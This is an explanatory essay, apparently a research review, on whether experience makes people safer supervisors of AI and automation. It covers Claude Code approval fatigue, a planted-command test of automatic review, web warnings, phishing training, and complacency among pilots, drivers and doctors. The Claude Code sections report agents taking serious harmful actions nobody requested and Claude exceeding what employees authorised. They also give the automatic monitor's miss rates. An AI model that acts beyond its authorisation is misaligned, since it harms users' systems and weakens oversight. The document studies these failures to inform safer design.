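
Meta's AI app launched in April 2025 with Discover, a public feed of users' conversations. Chats were private by default, but people pressed the Share button without realising where the chat would go. Some seemed to think the button saved the chat privately, according to Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025). Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'* describes public posts about bowel problems and a relative's tax liability, and a user who wrote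 "keep this private" on posts that were already public.

In June 2025 Meta added a warning that posted prompts are visible to everyone, though it seemed to appear only the first time someone shared. The Mozilla Foundation, which had petitioned Meta for clearer design, wrote in *Meta* (2025) that the company had made a warning screen mandatory only "briefly". Meta said that posting already took several steps, which were meant to add some friction.

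Extra steps don't help much if people misunderstand what the steps do. Engadget quotes the security expert Rachel Tobac, who observed that users don't expect a chatbot to have a social media feed because other chatbots don't have one. OpenAI's change removed the opportunity for this mistake, while Meta's still relied on users to read and understand a warning. Engadget reports that Business Insider noticed fewer text conversations in the Meta feed afterwards, but it could not tell whether the drop was permanent or what had caused it.

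Other companies did not learn much from OpenAI's experience. Later in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that chats with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, had also appeared in Google's search results, and that two users contacted by Forbes had not known theirs were there. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* describes another collection of chatbot conversations on the Internet Archive. Fortune reported that shared Claude conversations appeared in Google's results in July 2026, for at least the second time.

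The Claude users had pressed a button that creates a link, normally to send to one person or a small group, and ordinary users have little reason to expect a search engine to find it. These cases look more like a design fault than naive use. ChatGPT users who ticked the box, by contrast, could at least have read its label.

### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

Agent makers have often tried to prevent unwanted actions by having the agent ask the user first. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

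A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. If 97% of commands are safe and useful, an attentive user would approve 97% of them. Anthropic compares the approval rate for commands with users' responses to Claude's plans for whole tasks, which they reject 39% of the time. This shows that users do push back when they see a reason to, but the reason may be that they want a different approach rather than that they see a danger.

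Many users also turn off the approval questions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without approval. Anthropic says 5% allowed any such command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run freely, which gives the agent nearly as much access because Python can do almost anything on a computer. If both figures are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, almost everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent nearly full control. Some may not have realised this, since a rule about one program looks narrow.

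The share of users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Switching them off can be sensible on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it, but the figures do not show how many users worked that way. Most people who use a command-line programming tool have more technical skill than the general public, so a lack of basic computer knowledge probably does not explain these habits.

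### The planted command experiment

To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

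The testers blocked 143 commands, or 13.6%. An automatic check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that the check allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

Adding these testers' decisions to the automatic check would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to only 943. The two might work better together in practice, because a person may read three requests a day more carefully than a hundred.

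Testers also did worse in longer sessions, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the check's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester faced only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who approve without reading may also get through more requests, which would account for some of the fall. Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because most testers who faced the command early on missed it before they had much time to tire.

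The experiment covers a single session. How supervision changes over months of use is a separate question.

### Real sessions and the limits of the comparison

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, for example deleting rows from a company's live database. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check.

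These users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Those who approved commands by hand may have been working on riskier systems, which is a good reason to choose manual approval. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, 10,000 sessions in each mode would contain about six serious cases with manual approval and seven with the automatic check, and the automatic check's advantage would disappear. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates, so the comparison can't show which mode is safer overall.

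The experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence because people and the check judged the same commands. But the testers had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer whose own work is at risk, or who knows the project well enough to see that a command doesn't belong, might read more carefully. Anthropic also designed the study and has a commercial interest in showing that Claude can work for hours without interruption. These weaknesses could explain part of the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but probably not all of it, since the testers' rate would have to rise more than sixfold to match the check's.

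The check also missed 116 of the planted commands, or 11%, even though these were clearly dangerous. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee had authorised. With so few cases, its true miss rate could have been from about 9% to 30%. The employees had refused some of those actions themselves, so people do sometimes catch such errors in their own work.

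### Automatic review as the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and small-team plans. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on several of those plans. The review allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Users who had set a different default keep it. Companies on the Enterprise plan initially had to opt in.

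When a user enters this mode, the software also suspends any rule broad enough to let an agent run arbitrary code, such as the Python rules. A user who had given an agent too much control therefore regains some of it without having to find the mistake. The rules apply again if the user leaves the mode.

A better check could still lead to more total harm if people respond by giving agents more work. In the experiment, people let 910 dangerous commands through and the check let 116 through. If those rates held in real use, people would have to run almost eight times as many equally risky commands before more got through in total. Anthropic reports a much smaller increase: users of automatic review on its team and company plans complete about 25% more code changes. The danger is greater if people also give agents access to more valuable systems, because each missed command then does more damage.

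Anthropic still tells users to review Claude's actions themselves when the most valuable systems are involved. It acknowledged in an earlier account that automatic review is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The experiment suggests that few people keep checking that carefully for long, so anyone responsible for a live database would be safer giving the agent a copy or read-only access.

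## What web search and browser warnings showed about users

People have used search engines and web browsers for more than two decades, mostly without training, so research on web use could help show whether experience makes users safer. The evidence is indirect because each study covers a single session or a period of months, rather than following a person over years. It suggests that people show some caution, but the largest measured gains came from changes to the software.

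### Trust in the top result

Search engines put the results they rate most relevant at the top, and starting there usually works well. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) tested what happens when the order is wrong. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google* (2007) reports that 22 Cornell undergraduates each searched for answers to ten questions while a camera tracked their eyes. One group saw Google's results in their original order, another saw the first two swapped, and a third saw all ten in reverse. The students strongly preferred links near the top, even when the descriptions there were less relevant. Those given worse rankings looked more carefully but still did less well.

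Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 students in Germany. Position still influenced where the students looked, but they now chose what to click by its relevance. Students who saw the reversed list spent an average of 37.6 seconds on the results page, compared with 16.5 seconds for those who saw the normal order.

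This could mean that nine more years of searching had made people more discerning. But each group had only eight or nine students, and many were studying library and information management or a related subject, so they probably knew more about searching than most people.

People also don't necessarily believe the results they click on. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) describes three experiments in which people searched for answers about Covid-19, chose a result and rated how much they trusted some of the others. For accurate results, trust was unrelated to rank. People strongly distrusted misinformation even when it ranked high. This is encouraging, but most people had already heard a great deal about Covid-19, which may have helped them recognise false claims.

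### Searching for symptoms

Early research on medical searches focused mostly on fear. In *Cyberchondria*, White and Horvitz used the word for unfounded worry about common symptoms that grows as someone reads search results. Search Engine Land's *Cyberchondria* reports that the two Microsoft researchers examined a sample of 40 million pages and surveyed 500 of the company's employees. They also studied search logs. Digital Health's *Better search a cure for cyberchondria* (2008) reports that about 8,700 people in the logs had searched for one of the terms studied, and around 5% of them went on to search for something more serious or added words such as "fatal".

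That is roughly 435 people. The logs can't show how many worried needlessly, since some may have been right to suspect a serious illness. White and Horvitz placed much of the responsibility on search engine designers, whose rankings could cause unnecessary concern. In a later paper, White and Horvitz (2009) cited research in which 80% of American adults had looked for health information online and 75% did not check details such as the source and date.

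A decade later, searching seemed to help slightly and do little harm. Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, gave 5,000 American adults a short description of an illness and asked them to imagine that a close relative had it. Participants named up to three possible diagnoses and chose how urgently the person needed care. They then searched the internet however they liked, for 12 minutes on average, and answered again.

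| | Before searching | After searching |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among the three | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| Correct urgency (within a day, or less urgent) | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| Anxiety, on a five-point scale | 3.3 | 3.3 |

After searching, 478 people corrected their diagnoses, but 268 others switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The net gain was one correct diagnosis for about every 24 people who searched. This may overstate the benefit of searching, because the study had no comparison group that thought about the case for another 12 minutes without searching.

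About 85% of people kept their original diagnosis after searching, perhaps because they looked for pages that supported it. Personal experience of illness seemed to help more than searching did. People who rated their own health as poor were 16 percentage points more likely to name the right diagnosis than people in excellent health, after adjustment for age, education and other factors.

Levine and Mehrotra suggest that search engines may have become safer by directing people to better material. Several now display health information that major medical centres have reviewed. If this explains why searching did so little harm, users benefited from editorial work they may never have noticed.

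### Searching to check the news

Searching can mislead people when good sources are scarce. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, asked people to judge recent news stories. In the first of five experiments, with 3,006 participants, people encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate a false story as true than people who did not search, according to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*. The other four experiments gave consistent results.

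The 19% is a relative increase, so if 30 people in 100 would have believed a false story without searching, about 36 would believe it after searching. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. Aslett and colleagues also found that searching made people more likely to believe true stories from low-quality sources.

The difference from medical search probably has more to do with the pages available than with the people searching. Hospitals and health agencies have published pages about gallstones for years, but a false story that appeared yesterday may have few rebuttals, so someone who searches for its headline may mostly find other sites repeating it.

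### Teaching people to leave the page

Nieman Lab points out that this result is in tension with the common advice to open new tabs and see what other sites say, which Stanford researchers call lateral reading. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew developed the idea by watching ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. The fact-checkers soon left a site to find out who was behind it. Many of the historians and students stayed, and features that are easy to fake, such as a professional design, often misled them.

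Wineburg and colleagues later tested whether schools could teach the habit. Teachers in an urban school district gave 271 high school students six 50-minute lessons, and the researchers compared them with 228 students in ordinary classes. The students who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources. This is good evidence that teenagers can learn the skill, but the researchers matched the groups instead of assigning students at random, and the study does not show how long the habit lasts.

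Lateral reading differs slightly from the searches in the news experiments. Aslett and colleagues encouraged people to search but did not teach them how to choose among the results. A lateral reader asks who published a story before judging whether it is true, and a search for the publisher's name may bring up more independent information than a search for the headline. Aslett and colleagues want media literacy programmes to base their advice on methods that researchers have tested.

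Google has built part of this habit into its search page, where a small menu icon beside a result leads to information about the source. People can use it without knowing the technique, but they have to notice the icon and click on it.

### Browser warnings in the field

Browsers have tried to protect people at the moment of danger by showing a full-page warning. In many early laboratory studies, more than half of participants ignored browser warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured what people did in ordinary use, with data on more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users who shared usage statistics. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

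| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a phishing page, built to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Connection may not be secure (SSL warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings. The exception was Chrome's SSL warning. Browsers show SSL warnings when they cannot confirm that they have a private connection to the right site. These warnings are often false alarms, because a badly configured website can trigger one without an attack. False alarms were negligible for the other two types of warning.

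Chrome's wording and layout do not explain the whole gap between 33% and 70%. Firefox remembered which sites a user had accepted, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Chrome also did not let users bypass the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, so the count left out the cases where people would probably have been most careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this second difference could account for up to 15 of the 37 points.

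Technical skill did not reliably make people more cautious. Among Firefox users, those on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Linux gives no extra protection against a page that asks for a password. Skilled users may have been curious, or confident that they could look at a dangerous page safely. The pattern varied between browsers and types of warning, and the data did not include users' actual skill levels.

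People were also less likely to heed the warnings they saw most often. Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about the most common SSL error but 57.4% of warnings about an expired certificate, and they clicked through the common one faster. This resembles approval fatigue with AI agents, although some users may have correctly learned that the common error was usually harmless. Chrome users rarely sought an explanation, clicking "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of SSL warnings.

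Users can also be less likely to heed a warning about a website they know. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found that Chrome users consistently heeded malware warnings about sites they had not visited before, but responded less predictably to warnings about sites they had. A trusted site can still be dangerous if an attacker has broken into it.

### A redesign that worked without teaching

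Google then tried to write an SSL warning that people would understand. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes how the team replaced technical terms with short, plain sentences and lowered the reading level from about eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to continue behind "Advanced". They tested the changes on users of pre-release versions of Chrome in the summer of 2014.

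| Wording | Layout | Users who heeded the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new wording alone raised the share of browser warnings that users heeded by 1.2 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance. The new layout with a grey background added another 26 points. After Google released that version to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later, so novelty does not explain the change.

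Understanding improved only modestly. The researchers collected 7,537 survey responses about the wording of this warning and four others. One question asked what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers: the computer might get malicious software, or a hacker might read the email. With the new wording, 49.2% correctly chose the second answer, up from 37.7% with Chrome's old wording but still about what random guessing would produce.

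When asked which information was at risk on a bank's website, only 18% of people correctly picked bank statements, while 65% thought the attacker could see everything on the list, including documents on their own computer. Overestimating the risk at least encourages caution. People also correctly rated an attack as more likely when they were banking than when they were watching films.

The experiment is unusually good at separating the effects of design from those of learning. Millions more warnings a month ended with someone staying off a possibly unsafe site, and most of those people probably could not have explained the danger. But a person who leaves because the blue button looks like the obvious choice has learned nothing that would help in a program without such a button. Felt and colleagues also could not tell real attacks from false alarms, so some people who turned back missed a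 safe site.

### Phishing training at a hospital system

Many employers try to teach safe habits by sending staff fake phishing emails that take anyone who clicks to a training page. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested this at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. They randomly divided 19,789 employees into four groups that received different kinds of training and a control group that saw only an error page after clicking. Each employee got one fake email in each of eight months in 2023.

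The training groups' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's on average. The choice of email mattered far more. A message about a login problem fooled fewer than 2% of recipients, while one about a change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

A reduction of 1.7 percentage points does little for an organisation that one successful attack could harm. Suppose 50 employees receive the same email and each has a 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 99.5%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, the chance that at least one clicks is still 98.7%. A click does not always lead to a breach, though, because some people who followed the link might have stopped before typing in a password.

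The average effect was small partly because few people received much training. Only those who clicked saw the training page, so roughly four in ten members of the training groups never saw it. Between 37% and 51% of training sessions, depending on the type, ended as soon as the page opened, and people completed only 24%. The result is therefore better evidence of how well training works as employers usually deliver it than of what people could learn if they paid attention.

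A more hopeful result was that employees who completed an interactive lesson, with questions about an example email, had about 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but didn't finish it. The employees who finished may simply have been more careful people. Ho and colleagues argue against this because people who finished a static page of advice showed no such benefit. But answering a series of questions takes more effort than scrolling to the end of a page, so it may select for more careful people.

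The hospital also required annual security training. Employees who had completed it recently did no better than those who had completed it many months earlier. This could mean that the course taught nothing or that its effect never faded. The second explanation seems unlikely because, in earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review, people's scores on security quizzes rose after training but fell back to their old level within four or five months, and in one study within a month.

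Other trials of phishing training had mixed results. Lain and colleagues studied 14,000 employees over 15 months and found that those who received training clicked more often than those who received none. In a smaller later study, the same team found a slight benefit, but emails that merely warned of consequences for future mistakes worked just as well, which suggests that people needed a reminder more than information.

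Rozema and Davis (2025) found a clearer benefit in a randomised trial with about 4,000 employees of an American financial technology company. Interactive training increased reporting of suspicious emails by 37% relative to the control group. Reporting is useful to teach because one alert employee can help the security team protect everyone else. In *Beyond the Click*, Dawkins and Haney (2026) say the value of such training is still a "hotly-debated topic".

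### Protections that asked nothing of users

An accident during the hospital trial shows how much the email filter protects employees. To run the test, the security team had to set Microsoft's filter to let the fake messages through. In two of the months, someone set up this exception incorrectly for one group of employees, and the filter caught nearly all of the messages, so employees needed no skill to avoid those. Real attackers work hard to get past filters, so the same filter would miss more of their messages, but its effect would still be large compared with a gain of 1.7 points.

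Filters can do this because they examine every message before a person sees it and can use evidence from many other mailboxes. A user sees one email at a time, usually while trying to do something else.

Akhawe and Felt describe how Chrome and Firefox protect people from dangerous websites. Both browsers regularly download a list of known malicious and phishing sites from Google. When someone tries to open a site on the list, the browser checks that the listing is still current and then shows a warning. If a harmless page loads a malicious component from elsewhere, such as an infected advertisement, Firefox blocks the component without showing a warning. At the time of the study, Chrome blocked the whole page and showed a warning, which people may have disbelieved because they trusted the site.

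A browser shows an error page that the user cannot bypass if an attack is certain, and a warning that the user can override if there is a chance of a false alarm. This reduces the number of decisions users have to make, which matters if they pay less attention to each additional warning.

Encryption scrambles the data that passes between a browser and a website so that others on the network cannot read it. Users once had to look for a padlock symbol to know whether a page was encrypted, and in one study that Akhawe and Felt review, none of the 16 participants looked at it during normal browsing. Website owners and browser makers have since made encrypted connections the norm, so most people get this protection without checking for the padlock.

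None of these measures makes the web safe on its own. A phishing site can have a valid encrypted connection, a new malicious page may not be on any list yet, and a strict filter sometimes hides a message that someone needed. Ho and colleagues cite a 2023 IBM study in which phishing was still the largest single source of breaches, at 16%.

### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

A search results page lets users compare several sources and see where each comes from. In the German experiment, people spent more than twice as long on the page when the order of the results was reversed, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong. A chatbot usually combines its material into one answer, and users can't see any sources it left out. Many chatbots provide links, but the browser data give little reason to expect that most people will open them.

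But visible sources helped people less than one might hope. Most participants in the medical search study kept their first diagnosis after 12 minutes of reading, and searching made some false news more convincing. In the Oxford trial, the control group, who mostly searched the web, named relevant conditions more often than chatbot users but were no more likely to choose the right level of care. Users may therefore lose less than it seems when they no longer see a list of results, at least when they are deciding what to do.

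Unlike traditional search engines, chatbots can also ask for missing information, such as whether someone plans to eat a chloride substitute. They could ask what else might explain a symptom, which might help people who are attached to their first guess. But a chatbot that just agrees with that guess will strengthen it, and may be more persuasive than a web page written for a general audience.

The web's most successful protections will be hard to copy for AI advice. A phishing page is dangerous to almost anyone who opens it, so one blocklist can protect everybody. Advice to reduce a dose may be correct for one patient and dangerous for another, so a list of forbidden sentences can't separate the safe cases from the dangerous ones. Blocking suits AI agents better because some of their actions, such as deleting a live database or sending a password to an unknown address, are nearly always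 mistakes, whoever the user is. Software can block these actions before anyone has to decide whether to approve them.

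## What pilots, drivers and clinicians learn about automation

Pilots, plant operators and drivers have supervised automated systems for decades. Many use the same system for months or years, and some train for its failures, so they provide better evidence than web users do about whether experience makes people safer. People usually check a system less as they get used to it. Training in which the system fails can make them check more, but sometimes only for the kind of failure they experienced.

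### How complacency develops

Automation complacency begins as a reasonable response to a system that works. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe two feedback loops. In the first, each correct result increases a person's trust, so they put less effort into checking, and if nothing goes wrong, they check even less. In the second, a failure lowers their trust and they check more. One failure has a much stronger effect than one success, but a reliable system seldom fails.

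Suppose someone uses a system ten times a day, checks half of its outputs and catches every error in that half. If one output in 20 is wrong, they miss an error about every four days. If one in 1,000 is wrong, they miss one about every 200 days. The user of the better system has far fewer chances to learn that checking half is not enough, and learns nothing from a missed error that is never discovered.

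Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that experts are prone to automation bias, or overreliance on decision aids, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Experiments by Manzey's group show that training can still reduce it.

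Automation can mislead even highly trained pilots. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots who had to deal with ice forming on an aircraft. Automated advice helped when it was right. When it was wrong, the pilots did worse than with no advice, even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that something didn't fit. The effect was stronger when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the icing. Experience may not help either. Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not reported.

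People who check automation less are not always complacent, though. In one of Manzey and colleagues' experiments, participants learned which checks mattered, so they gradually stopped looking at readings that were useful but not essential and kept checking about 90% of the essential ones.

### Why taking over gets harder

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that better automation can make the human operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest. In a chemical plant, for instance, that usually means watching the controls and taking over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge gave several reasons why people do this badly:

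- Manual skills fade without use. An operator who takes over after months of watching may overcorrect, and then can't tell whether the plant is swinging because of a fault or because of the overcorrection.
- Operators who control a plant by hand know what state it is in. They used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for this.
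- Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.
- Companies often install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, who then has to judge whether those decisions are right.

Operators take over mainly when conditions are abnormal, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on supervisors who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might therefore need the most spending on training.

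The laboratory evidence on fading skills is mixed. Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students run a simulated life-support system, most of them with an automated aid. Every group got better at stabilising the system by hand except the students whose aid did nearly everything. But students with an aid improved at diagnosing faults as much as those without one. The experiment lasted hours, so it may understate a loss of skill that would take months or years to develop in a real job.

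### Training with real failures

Bainbridge also argued that people learn to handle a plant only by practising and seeing the results, and that they forget much of what they learn in a classroom. Manzey and other researchers in Berlin used the same life-support simulation to test a related idea, that people check an automated aid more carefully once they have seen it fail. The aid raises an alarm when something breaks and proposes a diagnosis, which participants can check by opening gauges and graphs.

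In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 participants used an automated diagnostic aid. Those who saw it make wrong diagnoses during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had not. But Manzey and colleagues report that about a fifth of all participants still followed a wrong diagnosis in the test.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then tested how 23 engineering students responded when a diagnostic aid missed faults. They warned everyone that the aid could fail. For one group, it also failed to report two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told participants which faults they had missed. In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and gave one wrong diagnosis.

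Manzey and colleagues later ran a larger experiment with 88 students. The aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and it gave all 88 one at the end.

| Experiment and type of failure | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues: overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Bahner and colleagues: overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
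| Bahner and colleagues: followed a wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |
| Manzey and colleagues: followed a wrong diagnosis | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Seeing a failure worked much better than hearing that failures were possible. The warned group caught up after the aid missed a fault during the test, so people can also learn this on the job, but the first failure there may hurt somebody.

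The lesson was also narrow, as students who had learned to watch for missed alarms were no better at spotting a wrong diagnosis from the same aid. This matters for chatbots, which people use for many unrelated tasks. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a court case may check every citation afterwards but still accept its advice about a drug without checking it.

Some students checked everything and still missed the error. Of the 11 students in the larger experiment who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. They had opened the readings without taking them in, so counting how often people open a source or a log overestimates how much they check.

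After the early failure, people's trust in the aid fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking stayed nearly complete throughout. The session lasted about two hours at most, so it is unknown whether one bad experience would still affect someone's checking a year later.

### Drivers and partial automation

Driver-assistance systems are closer to consumer AI because people buy them without special training. Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. The institute asked about 600 regular users whether they were comfortable treating their cars as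 self-driving. Of these, 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said yes, although all three systems require supervision.

Regular use had not corrected this belief. Design and marketing may explain part of the difference between brands. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television advertisements showed drivers clapping along to a song. But the brands' owners also differed in age and sex, so the survey can't show how much the product contributed.

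Other IIHS studies, conducted with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recorded what drivers did over about a month. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports on ten people who drove a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist. According to the corrected figures, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. Even a seventeenfold rise can be small in absolute terms if drivers hardly ever let go at first.

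IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two more studies. In one, 29 people in three successive groups drove the same Volvo model for a month. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third did not, but its members were already distracted more than 30% of the time they used the partial automation system.

In the second study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. If Autopilot did not detect their hands on the wheel, it showed a reminder, then gave louder warnings, and finally stopped the car and shut itself off for the rest of the trip. Over about 12,000 miles, drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or roughly one every three miles. About half came when a driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect.

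Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of louder warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time to avoid the louder warnings, but they looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of each reminder. A company that counted only the louder warnings might wrongly conclude that its drivers had become much safer. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few drivers, and one person caused 12 of the 16 shutdowns. Still, the pattern shows how people can learn to satisfy a safety check without doing what it is meant to ensure, much like someone who clicks "approve" on every request from an AI agent.

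### Driver monitoring and the Tesla recall

The Tesla in that study judged attention only by force on the steering wheel, so a nudge could satisfy it. A camera that watches the driver's face is harder to fool, but many systems still have gaps. In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, IIHS engineers tested 14 systems by covering the camera, hiding the driver's face, and having drivers look down or take their hands off the wheel. None met all the requirements, although Ford's came very close.

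Some systems switch off when the driver steers, while others stay on, and this difference may also matter. In a survey of 1,260 owners, people whose systems stay on were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep driving hands-free when most drivers would feel uneasy, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. One possible reason is that drivers hesitate to step in if they then have to switch the system back on. The results are based on what owners said they would do, not on observed driving.

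In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US to add stronger attention warnings to Autopilot through a software update. In April 2024, after crashes in updated cars, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating whether the update was adequate. No public study seems to have measured how much the recall improved drivers' attention. In September 2026 a member of Congress was still urging the regulator to act on drivers who sleep while using Tesla's systems, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). The problem had not gone away, though this doesn't show how common it was.

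Comma.ai, like Tesla, is under scrutiny. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports an investigation into openpilot, a driver-assistance system that people add to their own cars. All five crashes were into stopped vehicles, and they killed three people and injured 11. An investigation does not establish fault, and five crashes are weak evidence about risk without the number of miles driven.

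### Doctors who received wrong advice

The most direct evidence about chatbots comes from recent trials that gave doctors chatbot advice with planted errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme worked through six invented cases. They could consult GPT-4o's suggestions, and about 70% did. One group received correct suggestions, while the other received some with clinically significant errors.

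The training was relevant to the task. It covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output, according to the trial's registry entry, Akhtar (2025), *Trust or Verify?*. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports that three of the six cases contained errors, and that doctors who received the errors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. They were also 18.3 percentage points less likely to name the right diagnosis first. The newsletter reports a 14-point drop in the average score, although the averages differ by 11.6 points, perhaps because the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups.

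If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 23 points. Part of that gap was lost help rather than harm. The comparison group had correct advice for every case, so a doctor who spotted and ignored the bad advice would still have lacked the help that the others received. A third group with no AI would have shown how much worse wrong advice is than none.

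In the trial, 20 hours of training, professional knowledge and the freedom to ignore the chatbot did not fully protect doctors from its errors. AI-Rx concludes that "this isn't an education problem," but the trial doesn't support that, because every doctor in it had the training, and untrained doctors might have done worse. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong suggestions from an older kind of AI also lowered radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms at every level of experience, though the less experienced were more likely to follow them.

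In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompting doctors at the right moment would help. They gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the advice for three of them. Half the doctors also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other AI models, shown with a green, amber or red light.

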